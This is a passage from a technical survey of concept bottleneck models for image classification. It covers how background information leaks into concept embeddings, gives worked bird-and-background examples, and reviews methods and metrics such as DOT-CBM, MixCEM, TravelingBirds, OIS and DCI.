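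The word "disentangled" refers to two further losses. The first penalises similarity between pairs of patches, weighted by the saliency of both patches. It is therefore large only when both patches lie on the bird, and it pushes the wing's vector away from the head's. The second pushes the vectors of different concept names apart. The prior, rather than either of these losses, is meant to separate the bird from the water.

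### An example with four patches

Take a dark-winged bird over water, with two patches on the bird and two on the water, and the single concept "white wing". Suppose the model has learned from gulls that water goes with white wings, so its similarity to the concept is 0.7 for each water patch and 0.1 for each bird patch. With only one concept, each patch sends all its weight there. A natural score is 1 minus the total cost, which is the weighted average similarity. With equal weights it is

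0.25 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 0.40

If the prior gives each bird patch 0.4 and each water patch 0.1, it becomes

0.4 × (0.1 + 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.22

Now take a white-winged gull in a car park, with similarities of 0.7 on the bird and 0.1 on the tarmac.

| Photograph | Score with equal weights | Score favouring bird patches |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-winged bird over water | 0.40 | 0.22 |
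| White-winged gull in a car park | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The prior ranks the two birds correctly, whereas equal weights do not distinguish them. But the water still contributes 0.14 of the dark-winged bird's 0.22. With more concepts, "white wing" also has to share each patch's weight with the others.

Xie and colleagues print a different score for concept j, the sigmoid of 1 − minᵢ(qᵢⱼdᵢⱼ), which uses only the patch with the smallest product of amount and transport cost. That product can be small because the patch matches well or because it sends almost nothing. In the example, favouring the bird patches would raise the dark-winged bird's score from 0.716 to 0.725 and lower the gull's from 0.716 to 0.713, the reverse of the intended effect. With hundreds of patches, every score would be close to 0.73. The code behind the published results therefore probably computes something else.

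### What the matching achieves

When every model used the same image network and concept list, DOT-CBM scored 85.4% on CUB, compared with 82.1% for Coop-CBM, the best baseline, and 80.5% for a CEM. Xie and colleagues also drew a box around the hottest area of each heatmap and compared it with the annotated part. DOT-CBM's average precision on CUB was 53.5, compared with 45.2 for Coop-CBM and 30.9 for the CEM. The baselines needed a separate saliency method to produce heatmaps. In the supplementary material, a method better suited to transformers improved two of the baselines by only one or two points.

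To test changed backgrounds, the birds were cut out and placed on plain colours. Each species appeared on its own colour 80% of the time in training, but only 30% of the time in the shifted test. LaBo is a CBM whose concepts come from a language model.

| Model | Familiar colours | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 86.9% | 27.7% |
| CEM | 84.0% | 34.0% |
| LaBo | 85.3% | 39.4% |
| DOT-CBM without the saliency prior | 86.5% | 36.9% |
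| DOT-CBM | 87.2% | 49.7% |

The prior accounts for the whole advantage, since DOT-CBM does worse than LaBo without it. A similar test on dog breeds gave the same pattern (40.8% without the prior, 52.4% with it). So the robustness comes mainly from the pretrained network's ability to find the object, which a flat coloured background makes easy. Even with the prior, DOT-CBM lost 37.5 points.

The benefit of the disentanglement losses is harder to judge. Adding them to a model with transport and priors raised accuracy on CUB by half a point and the overlap between heatmap and part from 0.61 to 0.66. Xie and colleagues also list a version with these losses alone, but its reported accuracy is identical to Coop-CBM's on all four datasets, so the figures were probably copied from one model to the other.

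Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a saliency prior will fail on images unlike those used in pretraining. They replace it with a learned query for each concept, which weights each patch and the global vector. Their model reached 89.1% accuracy on CUB, though with a different image network. Their results also show that accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model's concepts are relevant. When they removed one of the losses, accuracy on CUB was still 88.5%, but the share of top-scoring concepts that GPT-4o judged relevant to the photograph fell from 72% to 38%.

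*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) relies on a person to list the parts and assign each concept to one. The model then predicts each concept from only its assigned part's vector. This fixed assignment is easy to audit, but every new domain requires a part list.

### Background information inside the region

Even a rigid connection controls only which vectors a concept is computed from, and those vectors may already contain information about the scene. Every layer of a vision transformer lets each patch draw on all the others, so a vector at the position of a bird's wing can also describe the water. A concept computed only from that vector would then include information about the water, even though its heatmap lies entirely on the bird. This argument is based on the architecture. In a related measurement, Xie and colleagues found that patches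 on the object have very similar vectors, but they did not test whether those vectors predict the background.

The same objection applies to RECEM's heatmaps. Part-detection scores measure where a concept's weight comes from, and the coloured-background test measures how far predictions depend on the scene. Neither measures what a concept vector contains. That requires a test that does not rely on heatmaps. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) offers a partial test by deleting a concept's region and checking whether the concept's score falls. A fall shows that the model uses the region, but it may also use the background.

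Some concepts have no specific region. Raman and colleagues exclude global concepts from their study because a concept that depends on the whole image has no area outside it to test, so every model would pass. For "ocean", the relevant region is the background. DOT-CBM gives each patch one weight for all concepts, so a prior that lowers the weight of sea patches to keep them from affecting "flippers" also reduces the evidence for "ocean", although the matching can still assign most of the remaining weight on those patches to "ocean". On Places365, a dataset of scenes where the surroundings determine the class, DOT-CBM scored 44.1%, only slightly above the 43.7% of a CBM without patch matching. Fine-tuning the image network on the task raised the score to 47.2%.

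## When background and concept occur together in training

In the two-bit example, separate coin flips set the wing and the background, so the two were independent. In photographs, wings and backgrounds are rarely independent. Gulls live by the sea, so white wings and water appear together, and accurate codes for the two are correlated. Penalizing dependence between the codes therefore pushes a model away from the accurate ones.

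### Accurate codes that share half a bit

Let C be the wing color (black or white) and B the background (forest or sea), with both values of each equally common. This time, C and B agree in 90% of the training photographs.

| Photograph | Share of training set | Wing and background |
|---|---|---|
| Black wing, forest | 45% | Match |
| White wing, sea | 45% | Match |
| Black wing, sea | 5% | Mismatch |
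| White wing, forest | 5% | Mismatch |

Someone who knows the wing is still slightly unsure about the background. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Knowing the wing (C) reduces uncertainty about the background (B) from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so C and B share 0.53 bits. A penalty on dependence between the two codes therefore raises the loss of a model whose concept code is exactly C and whose nuisance code is exactly B, even though neither code contains anything it should not.

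The model can avoid the penalty by using a different nuisance code, M, that records only whether wing and background mismatch. M is "yes" for 10% of black-winged birds and 10% of white-winged birds, so it is independent of C. The decoder can still recover the background from C and M, because a black-winged bird with a mismatch must be over the sea.

| Concept code | Nuisance code | Information shared by the codes | Reconstruction |
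|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | 0.53 bits | Perfect |
| C | M | None | Perfect |
| C, B | constant | None | Perfect |

With independent coin flips, B and M both passed every test, which was the reference ambiguity of Szabó and colleagues. Correlation between the flips favours M over B.

M does not describe the background. A black-winged bird at sea and a white-winged bird in a forest have the same value of M, and repainting a bird's wing changes M even though the scene stays the same. This does not harm a classifier that reads only C. Under the definition of content-style separation that Marconato and colleagues use, the concept part must not respond to the background, but the nuisance part may respond to the concept, so the pair (C | M) qualifies. However, a dependence penalty usually updates both codes, so training can also lower the penalty by making the concept code represent the wing less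 accurately. The concept loss then has to counteract this.

A covariance penalty fails differently, because it can be zero even when the nuisance code contains the entire concept. If black wings and forest backgrounds are coded as 1, and white wings and sea backgrounds as −1, the covariance of the wing color C and the background B is 0.8. The nuisance code N = B − 0.8C then has zero covariance with C. But N equals 0.2 for a black wing in a forest, −0.2 for a white wing at sea, −1.8 for a black wing at sea and 1.8 for a white wing in a forest. These four values are all different, so N alone reveals both the background and the wing color.

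The minimal CBM's penalty avoids both problems because it compares only photographs with the same concept label. A concept code equal to C contains no information about the background beyond what is already in the label, however strongly the label and the background are correlated.

### When the data cannot decide

If wing and background agree in every training photograph, a concept network that uses the wing and one that uses the trees give the same output on all of them. Any loss computed from these images and their labels is the same for both networks, even with a decoder or an adversary added. Only something outside the data, such as pretraining or the architecture, can favour the wing.

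*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* shows how much architecture can matter. Restricting the image network to small local patches cut the species accuracy recoverable from the concept scores from 72% to 43%. That is close to the 37.5% that classifiers reach when given the annotators' own concept labels for each photograph. However, a network restricted to small patches can still use the wrong patch for a concept, as the models' reliance on the head showed.

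At 90% agreement, the concept labels separate the two networks, since the one that relies on the trees gets 10% of the labels wrong. This works only if the labels describe what is in each photograph. The same audit found that CUB's species-level labels match the per-image annotations for about 82% of image–concept pairs. A network that matched the per-image annotations perfectly would therefore get about 18% of its training labels wrong, and a background that agreed with the labels 90% of the time would fit them better. The 82% is an average over concepts, and some of the mismatch comes from careless annotators, but the comparison suggests that concept supervision on CUB does little to prevent a network from relying on correlated backgrounds.

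### What theory requires

Images alone cannot settle which code should hold what. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about the model or the data. Their argument is easiest to see with two independent factors that each follow a standard bell curve, say wing darkness w and tree cover t. Define two new variables:

a = (w + t) / √2 and b = (w − t) / √2

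These are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A decoder that receives a and b can recover w and t and draw the same images as before. A variational autoencoder's training objective does not favor either pair, although a and b each mix the wing with the trees. The theorem extends this to any larger number of independent factors.

In follow-up work, Locatello and colleagues found that labels for well under 1% of the images were enough to pick out well-disentangled models. Their datasets were mostly synthetic and contained the factors in every combination, whereas here the background and concept occur together. Concept models also tend to be trained with plenty of labels for the concepts and none for the background.

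The most useful result for correlated data, from von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), relies on pairs of images instead of labels. Each pair is an image and an altered version that has the same content but may differ in style. The encoder learns to give both versions the same code while spreading its codes as widely as possible over the whole dataset. Under suitable conditions, the code then contains all of the content and none of the style. The proof allows style to depend on content, so it still holds when gulls and water are correlated.

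In the two-bit example, the altered version would show the same bird against the other background. The code must be the same for both images, so it cannot depend on B or M. This works even at 100% agreement, because the altered images include combinations that the original photographs lack.

The theorem requires alterations that never change the content but can change every aspect of the style. Cropping and tinting, two standard alterations, don't meet these conditions for birds, because tinting changes the wing colour and neither can replace the sea with a forest. The theorem also separates the content from the scenery only as a whole, so separating "black wing" from "hooked beak" within the content still requires concept labels.

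### Reconstruction results that assume the answer

The theorem that perfect reconstruction keeps different combinations of concepts apart may seem to offer a way round these limits. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved it for neuro-symbolic models, in which a network predicts concepts and a set of logical rules turns them into a label. Two of their assumptions exclude correlated backgrounds:

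- In the data, style is independent of the true concepts. Wing and background violate this as soon as they are correlated.
- The encoder and decoder already separate content from style, so that p(c, z | g, s) = p(c | g) p(z | s), where g is the true content, s the true style, and c and z are the codes for them. The code M violates this because it depends on both wing and background.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* keeps the separation assumption when it extends the theorem to models that also learn their classifier.

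Both works also include experiments on data that lacks some combinations of concepts. Marconato and colleagues first trained models on tasks whose data contained every combination. Between 83% and 100% of these models reached high label accuracy with the wrong concepts. Forcing each learned concept to depend on only one true concept reduced this share to zero.

They then removed most of the combinations. The model had to add two handwritten digits, but it saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and the digits in each pair were either both even or both odd. A model trained on these pairs can swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. Processing each digit separately no longer helped. The table gives the concept F1 score, where 100 is perfect, for three kinds of model.

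| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and some concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Some concept labels and an entropy loss | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction helped only alongside concept labels, and not in every model. It did nothing by itself, because a decoder can rebuild digits just as well when the model mixes up their names, as long as each digit still gets its own name. The entropy loss, which encourages the model to use all its concept values equally often, was usually more useful.

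Even complete concept labels may not be enough, because the classifier can also learn from correlations between concepts. In the 2025 work, a model had to classify whether the sum of two digits was odd. Training included every parity pattern except an even digit followed by an odd one. With all concepts labelled, the label F1 score was 0.97 on familiar patterns and 0.40 on the missing one. The score on the missing pattern rose to 0.97 only after the experimenters also trained the classifier on true concepts paired with their labels. A bird model could likewise encode "white wing" cleanly and still misuse it, because the classifier can rely on either of two concepts that nearly always occur together in training.

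### TravelingBirds

TravelingBirds, Koh and colleagues' variant of CUB, tests for these problems on photographs. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scenes, and each species has its own randomly chosen scene category in training. The black-billed cuckoo, for example, appears on forest paths in training and in coffee shops at test time. The table compares error rates on TravelingBirds and ordinary CUB.

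| Model | Species errors, CUB | Species errors, TravelingBirds | Increase (points) | Concept errors, CUB | Concept errors, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | 45.2 | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 28.3 | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 25.3 | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 24.2 | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The joint CBM's lead of four percentage points over the independent CBM disappeared on TravelingBirds. Some of that lead may therefore have come from information outside the concepts, which stopped being useful when the scenes changed.

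Shared concepts, which Koh and colleagues credit for the CBMs' smaller increase, do not fully explain it. Each scene category still belongs to exactly one species in training, and the species determines all 112 concept labels, so a network that recognised only the scene could predict every concept label in the training set. To predict "black wing" this way, it would have to learn the scenes of all the black-winged species as one group, which is probably harder than detecting the wing's colour. The CBMs seem to have relied less on this shortcut because it was hard to learn, since the training labels did not rule it out.

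Cai and colleagues trained RECEM on ordinary photographs, where any link between background and concept has many exceptions. The TravelingBirds training set has no such exceptions, which makes it a much harder test.

The result also depends on the concepts. Koh and colleagues call theirs a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) supports their caution. It compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM, which adds concepts to an already trained network. On CUB and on RIVAL-10, another dataset with concept annotations, the bottleneck changed which image changes the model was sensitive to, but did not consistently make predictions more robust to geometric and semantic changes. These tests changed the images given to trained models and did not tie backgrounds to classes during training, so they limit how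 far the TravelingBirds result generalises without contradicting it.

### Swapping backgrounds during training

The remedies for correlated data all add information about which combinations of bird and scene are possible. Swapping backgrounds needs the least annotation, only a mask for each bird. CUB already includes these masks, and a segmentation model could produce them for other datasets.

Pasting half of the birds in the 90% example onto randomly chosen backgrounds lowers overall agreement to 70%, because the pasted half matches 50% of the time. The shared information falls from 0.53 to 0.12 bits. If all the original photographs match, pasting half of the birds lowers agreement to 75% and the shared information to 0.19 bits. The concept labels can then distinguish the wing from the trees, which was impossible when every photograph matched. Pasting every bird onto a random background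 removes the correlation altogether.

Training can also pair each original with its pasted copy and penalise any difference between their concept embeddings. This follows the 2021 theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues more closely than adding the copies as extra photographs does. The penalty should not apply to "ocean" or any other concept for which the scene is evidence.

Pasting leaves visible edges. If only the copies have them, a network can learn to rely on the wing when it detects an edge and on the scenery when it does not. It would then do well on pasted birds but fail on an ordinary photograph of a gull in a car park. If every bird is cut out and pasted, including those returned to a familiar kind of scene, the edges no longer distinguish the copies from the other images.

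### Labelling the nuisance

A background label for each photograph makes it possible to measure the unwanted information directly. However, making the concept code independent of this label repeats the original mistake when background and concept are correlated. In the 90% example, 90% of birds in forests have black wings, compared with 10% of birds at sea, so an accurate concept code has to depend on the background label.

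The right condition holds the concept fixed:

I(Z; B | C) = 0

where Z is the concept code. Among black-winged birds alone, the code should not reveal whether a bird is in a forest or at sea. This is weaker than the label-only definition, because Z may still contain the shade of black or any other detail that has nothing to do with the scene. Reweighting is a simpler alternative. If each mismatched photograph counts nine times as much as a matched one, all four combinations have equal weight, and C and B are independent in the weighted data. Both methods require some mismatches, and at 100% agreement there are none to compare or reweight.

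*Red Panda* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) uses nuisance labels for a related task, detecting unusual images. For instance, a user might want to find unusual shoes in a collection of mostly photographs without flagging every sketch. The encoder learns a code with the same distribution for every value of the nuisance label, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code and the label. Because the decoder receives the true label instead of a learned nuisance code, that input cannot come to represent "mismatch" instead of "background".

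The encoder's code can still depend on the background, so Cohen and colleagues note that matching the distributions is necessary but not sufficient. In the wing example, M is "yes" for 10% of birds both in forests and at sea, so its distribution is the same in both places. M also allows perfect reconstruction when the background label is given. Yet the same black-winged bird would have a different code in each place. Concept labels would rule out this solution, but their method doesn't use any. They report that the codes still often line up correctly in practice.

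Such labels can be easy to obtain. The pretrained vision-language model CLIP distinguished photographs from sketches with 99.97% accuracy on a dataset of shoes. Backgrounds with several elements would be harder to label, and an automatic labeller covers only the nuisances that someone thought to specify.

If the concept list names the backgrounds, one can also delete those concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tests this on images of land birds and water birds whose backgrounds predict the class in training. Retraining with only the bird concepts raised performance on the worst groups by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Hoeffding model and by about 13 for a linear CBM. Overall performance also rose slightly.

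Deleting the background weights without retraining was much less successful. For the Hoeffding model, performance rose by 40 points on land birds over water, but fell by 23 points on water birds over land and by 53 on water birds over water. This suggests that the model classified most birds as land birds once it had lost its evidence for water. A classifier trained with background concepts seems to put too little weight on the birds themselves, and deletion does not correct this. Deletion also assumes that the remaining concept scores contain no background information. If "webbed feet" partly encodes water, removing the concept "water" does not remove that information.

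### Collecting several environments

A third option needs photographs from several places or periods in which wing and background are correlated to different degrees. It requires a record of which collection each photograph came from, but no background labels.

Suppose wing colour and background agree in 90% of the images in one collection and 60% in another. A network that uses the background gets 90% of the concept labels right in the first and 60% in the second, while one that uses the wing is equally accurate in both. Training can therefore penalise a model whose best classifier differs between collections. If a wing seen against a forest is black with probability 0.9 in one collection and 0.6 in the other, no single classifier based on the forest is best for both.

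Extra collections help only if the correlation between background and concept varies between them. Ten seabird collections from ten coasts would all show gulls over water, so together they would be no more informative about white wings than one collection. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* notes that Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied when several environments are enough to identify concepts that a representation encodes linearly. Their analysis does not include class labels, so it does not directly cover a CBM.

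### Corrections that the background undermines

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that if the background remains in an embedding, a user's corrections to the concepts often fail to fix errors on unfamiliar inputs. They called this problem leakage poisoning in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*.

After a correction, a CEM's embedding still contains information from the image. This information helps the classifier on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones it can take values that were absent from training. When the experimenters corrected every concept, a CEM was still much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, while an ordinary CBM was equally accurate on both.

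They propose a minimum standard for any concept model. After a correction, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only the corrected concepts. Otherwise, the user would get more accurate predictions by ignoring the image. Models that use information beyond the concepts often failed to meet this standard on noisy images.

MixCEM, their alternative, shrinks a concept's residual embedding when the model is unsure of the concept. For concept k, the active embedding is

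cₖ⁺ = gₖ⁺ + (1 − H(pₖ)) rₖ⁺(x)

where gₖ⁺ is the same for every photograph, rₖ⁺(x) is the residual computed from the photograph x, and H(pₖ) is the uncertainty in the predicted probability, in bits. At pₖ = 0.5 the uncertainty is 1 bit and the residual disappears. Training also drops residuals at random and adds a loss for predicting the class from the fixed embeddings alone, given the true concepts.

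Most of the evidence comes from tests on images with random black and white pixels, not changed backgrounds. In a version of CUB with a quarter of the concepts, a CEM and MixCEM both classified about 74% of clean images correctly. With noise in 5% of the pixels, and before any corrections, accuracy fell to 24.1% for the CEM and 29.7% for MixCEM. MixCEM's advantage was larger after corrections, including on images that were blurred, shrunk or distorted.

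The experimenters also trained models on TravelingBirds. With an incomplete concept list, MixCEM was more accurate than the best earlier models before and after corrections, whether or not the scenes still matched the species. When the scenes were changed and every concept was corrected, it beat IntCEM by more than ten percentage points. But with the full concept list and no corrections, ProbCBM did better than MixCEM on changed scenes. ProbCBM also uses concept embeddings that are the same for every photograph, and the experimenters suggest that such embeddings help by blocking information unrelated to the concepts.

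MixCEM's safeguard shrinks the residual as the model becomes less certain about the concept. Noise tends to increase this uncertainty, but a new background need not. If a gull stands in a car park with its white wing in full view, the model may still predict "white wing" with a probability of 0.95. The uncertainty is then 0.29 bits, so 71% of the residual remains, including anything it encodes about the car park.

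## Testing whether the separation worked

A model can do well on every loss described so far and still store background details, such as the car park, in its embedding for "white wing". Five tests help detect this. They are best run in order, starting with concept accuracy, because a model that has lost the concept passes most tests for leakage. For example, an embedding that is identical for every photograph reveals nothing about the background.

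### Concept accuracy

High concept accuracy shows that the embedding still contains the concept, but it doesn't rule out irrelevant information. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, using dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. They trained one CBM on plain images and another on images whose background colour matched their class 75% of the time. On plain test images, both models recognised the concepts about equally well, but the second was much worse at predicting the class, even though the concepts fully determine it. Its classifier had apparently learned to use traces of background colour in the concept scores.

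Parisini and colleagues give a starker example on Shapes3D. They trained two CBMs with different weights on the concept loss, and both scored 100% on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model matched a classifier trained on true concepts, and the other scored 67 percentage points lower.

### Embeddings before and after a background swap

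The next test changes only the background and measures how far each embedding moves. A large movement shows that the embedding depends on the scene, or on the edges left by pasting. The RECEM example showed that cosine similarity can be misleading here. A better measure compares the movement with the effect of the concept itself:

(average change in the concept's score after the swap) / (average score when present − average score when absent)

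*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses this ratio for concept scores read from language models. A ratio of 0 means the swap causes no net shift, and a ratio of 1 means it moves the score as far as changing the concept would. Klein also reports the average absolute change, because increases in some scores can cancel decreases in others. As a further check, Klein makes placebo edits that change neither the concept nor the nuisance. For birds, a placebo would be pasting a gull onto a different stretch of sea. For a CEM, one would apply the ratio to distances between whole vectors, because the classifier receives the vectors and not only the probabilities.

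Even a ratio close to zero doesn't prove that the separation worked, because a classifier given noiseless embeddings can still detect the scene from a tiny shift in them.

### A fresh probe for the background

A probe is a small network trained to predict the background from the frozen embeddings. It should be non-linear. It should also be newly trained, because Elazar and Goldberg's attacker networks recovered information that the adversary used in training had missed.

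The result needs the right baseline. In the earlier example, where wing colour and background agree in 90% of photographs, a probe that scores 90% on the "black wing" embedding has found no leakage, because the wing colour alone allows that. Almudévar and colleagues deal with this by training two probes, one on the concept labels C alone and one on the labels together with the codes Z. The leakage about nuisance N is the difference between their average losses:

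Ĥ(N | C) − Ĥ(N | C, Z)

In the 90% example, the first probe has a loss of 0.47 bits. If adding the embeddings raises accuracy to 97%, with errors equally likely in every photograph, the loss falls to 0.19 bits and the leakage is 0.28 bits. Almudévar and colleagues' uncertainty reduction ratio divides the leakage by the total uncertainty H(N), which is 1 bit here, and gives 28%. With correlated data this ratio cannot reach 100%, even if the background can be predicted perfectly from the embeddings. Dividing by H(N | C) instead would allow it to reach 100%, and the two ratios are equal when the nuisance is independent of the concepts.

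If the probe beats the baseline on held-out photographs, the embedding contains background information, but if it doesn't, the probe may simply have failed to detect it. Training the same probe on the image network's shared features helps to interpret a negative result. If it fails there too, it is probably too weak, unless the network has discarded the background altogether. The nuisance code is also worth probing, both alone and with the concept labels added, because a code that records whether wing and background mismatch reveals the background only when combined with the wing label.

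Pasting CUB birds onto random scenes from a labelled collection provides the missing background labels and lowers the baseline to chance. The published probe results for CUB do not cover backgrounds. Almudévar and colleagues instead used attributes left out of the concept list as the nuisances, and the ratio was between 2.4% and 4.5% for every model. The models differed more clearly on CIFAR-10, where a CEM scored 27% and an ordinary network 20%.

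### Interventions

Giving the classifier the true concepts tests whether it uses them as a person would. Parisini and colleagues define an intervention score as the accuracy of a classifier trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the full model after someone corrects every concept. They regard a poor result as proof of leakage, but a good result does not rule leakage out.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give an example of failed separation. They compared two CBMs with similar accuracy on dSprites, one passing probabilities to its classifier and the other passing raw scores. Correcting randomly chosen concepts improved the first model but made the second, which had higher leakage scores, much worse. The two models require different kinds of correction, which could have explained the result, so the researchers repeated the test with two raw-score models whose classifiers differed in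 size. Again, the model that got worse had the higher leakage scores.

This test is much less informative for CEMs. Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs with more leakage can respond better to corrections, because an embedding keeps its extra information after a correction. Zabounidis and colleagues gave the classifier another photograph's concepts, which is a useful additional test. Either test should also include photographs with changed backgrounds.

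### Accuracy on changed backgrounds

Accuracy under background shift matters most to users, but it is the least specific test. Accuracy can drop for several reasons, so the test needs a control group of birds pasted onto familiar scenes, which the TravelingBirds and RECEM experiments lacked. Stable accuracy does not prove that the embeddings are free of background information, because the classifier may give that information little weight.

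Reporting concept accuracy as well as class accuracy makes the test more useful. If both fall, the concept predictions depended on the scene. If only class accuracy falls, as in the dSprites experiment, the concepts are still recognisable and the classifier was probably relying on something else in their representations. Cai and colleagues report only class accuracy for RECEM on changed backgrounds, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

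### The Oracle Impurity Score

Three summary scores often stand in for these tests. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures whether a concept's representation reveals too much about the other concepts. For every pair of concepts i and j, a small network learns to predict the true label of j from the representation of i. Its AUC on held-out data becomes entry (i, j) of a matrix π(ĉ, c). A second matrix, π(c, c), comes from repeating this with the true label of i in place of its representation. For k concepts,

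OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. OIS is therefore twice the root-mean-square difference between the matrices. It runs from 0 to 1, and papers often multiply it by 100.

If two concepts, "black wing" and "hooked beak", are independent, each concept's true labels predict themselves with an AUC of 1 and the other concept's labels with an AUC of 0.5. If the learned "black wing" representation predicts "hooked beak" with an AUC of 0.8 and the other AUCs match those of the true labels, the only difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and OIS is (2/2) × 0.3 = 0.3.

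### Whether OIS assumes independent concepts

Cai and colleagues say RECEM has a poor OIS on CUB because the metric assumes that concepts are independent. Almudévar and colleagues describe OIS as allowing for dependence between concepts, as do Galliamov and colleagues. The definition supports the second view, because subtracting π(c, c) removes the extent to which the true labels already predict one another. Cai and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues as the source for OIS. That paper has an informal test that compares predictions with chance, which is correct only for independent concepts. OIS dates from 2023 and was designed to generalise that test.

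Correlation still affects OIS in two ways. The first is that it leaves less room for leakage to show. Suppose the labels "black wing" and "black back" agree 90% of the time, with both values of each equally common, so that each predicts the other with an AUC of 0.9. If both representations leak completely, each AUC rises to 1 and

OIS = √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

If the concepts were independent, the same complete leak would raise each AUC from 0.5 to 1, giving an OIS of 0.71. Correlation between concepts therefore tends to make OIS understate leakage.

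The second effect gives Cai and colleagues' explanation some support. A true label has only two values, while an embedding can record how dark a wing is. If birds with darker wings also tend to have darker backs, the wing's shade predicts "black back" better than the label "black wing" does, and OIS counts the improvement as impurity. But this applies to CEMs as much as to RECEM.

OIS also has weaknesses unrelated to correlation:

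- It includes only the named concepts. It can register a background that helps to predict them, as it did in the dSprites experiment, but not one that predicts none of them.
- It uses unaltered images. Raman and colleagues found that OIS indicated no impurity in CBMs whose predictions changed when distant parts of the image changed. The same was true of its companion, the Niche Impurity Score, which looks for information spread across several representations.
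- It depends on the small networks. On CUB's 112 concepts, the learned representations alone require 112² = 12,544 of them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report stable scores once these networks have at least 32 hidden units, but Parisini and colleagues found large variation when they evaluated the same model repeatedly.

Random errors also raise the score, because squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. This may help explain why Parisini and colleagues obtained clearly non-zero scores for hard CBMs, which pass only yes-or-no concepts to the classifier. Some of these scores were as high as those of models with substantial leakage.

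### The DCI disentanglement score

Eastwood and Williams introduced the DCI framework in 2018, naming it after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Its disentanglement score measures whether each number in a code is useful for predicting only one concept. One trains a predictor for each concept and records how important each number i was for concept j, written Rᵢⱼ. Dividing by the total for that number gives shares Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. With K concepts, the score for number i is

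Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

As with the alignment score for GlanceNets, a number scores 1 if all its importance is for one concept and 0 if its importance is spread evenly across the concepts, and the overall average gives more weight to important numbers. For example, suppose one number has 90% of its importance for the wing and 10% for the beak, so it scores 0.53. If a second, equally important number is useful only for the beak, it scores 1, and the overall score is about 0.77.

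The weakness is that a number's importance depends on which other numbers are available. If the beak's own number already predicts the beak perfectly, a second copy of that information in the wing's number can't improve the prediction, so it gets little importance and barely lowers the score.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared DCI disentanglement and OIS on two hand-made codes for five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure code, each true concept was a random number between 0.95 and 1, and each false one a random number between 0 and 0.05. In the impure code, they divided each of these ranges into 16 slots and used the choice of slot to record which of the other four concepts were true, so a single number was enough to recover all five. DCI disentanglement fell only from 99.99% for the pure code to 99.50% for the impure one, while OIS rose from 4.7% to 22.6%.

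OIS also missed much of this leak. At the correlation used, two true labels predict each other with an AUC of about 0.58. Networks that read the slots perfectly would have given an OIS of about 75%, so the small networks recovered only part of the information. Any probe can underestimate leakage in the same way.

Correlated concepts can also lower a DCI score, even when the number for each concept is accurate. For example, a predictor for "black head" may also use the number for "black back". DCI treats each number separately, so applying it to embeddings requires adding up the importance of the numbers within each vector.

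### The Concept Alignment Score

The Concept Alignment Score (CAS) comes from the 2022 paper that introduced CEMs. For each concept, it groups the embeddings of the test photographs into clusters and measures how far knowing a photograph's cluster reduces uncertainty about the concept's label C:

homogeneity = 1 − H(C | cluster) / H(C)

Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains only one label and 0 if the clusters give no information about the label. The concept alignment score (CAS) averages homogeneity over all concepts and many numbers of clusters.

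The following example shows how it can miss leakage. Each embedding has two numbers, one for the wing and one for the scene. Black-winged birds are at (3, 1) in forests and (3, −1) at sea, while white-winged birds are at (−3, 1) in forests and (−3, −1) at sea. All four kinds are equally common.

| Number of clusters | How the embeddings divide | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | By wing colour | 1 |
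| 3 | By wing colour, with one colour also split by scene | 1 |
| 4 | By wing colour and scene | 1 |

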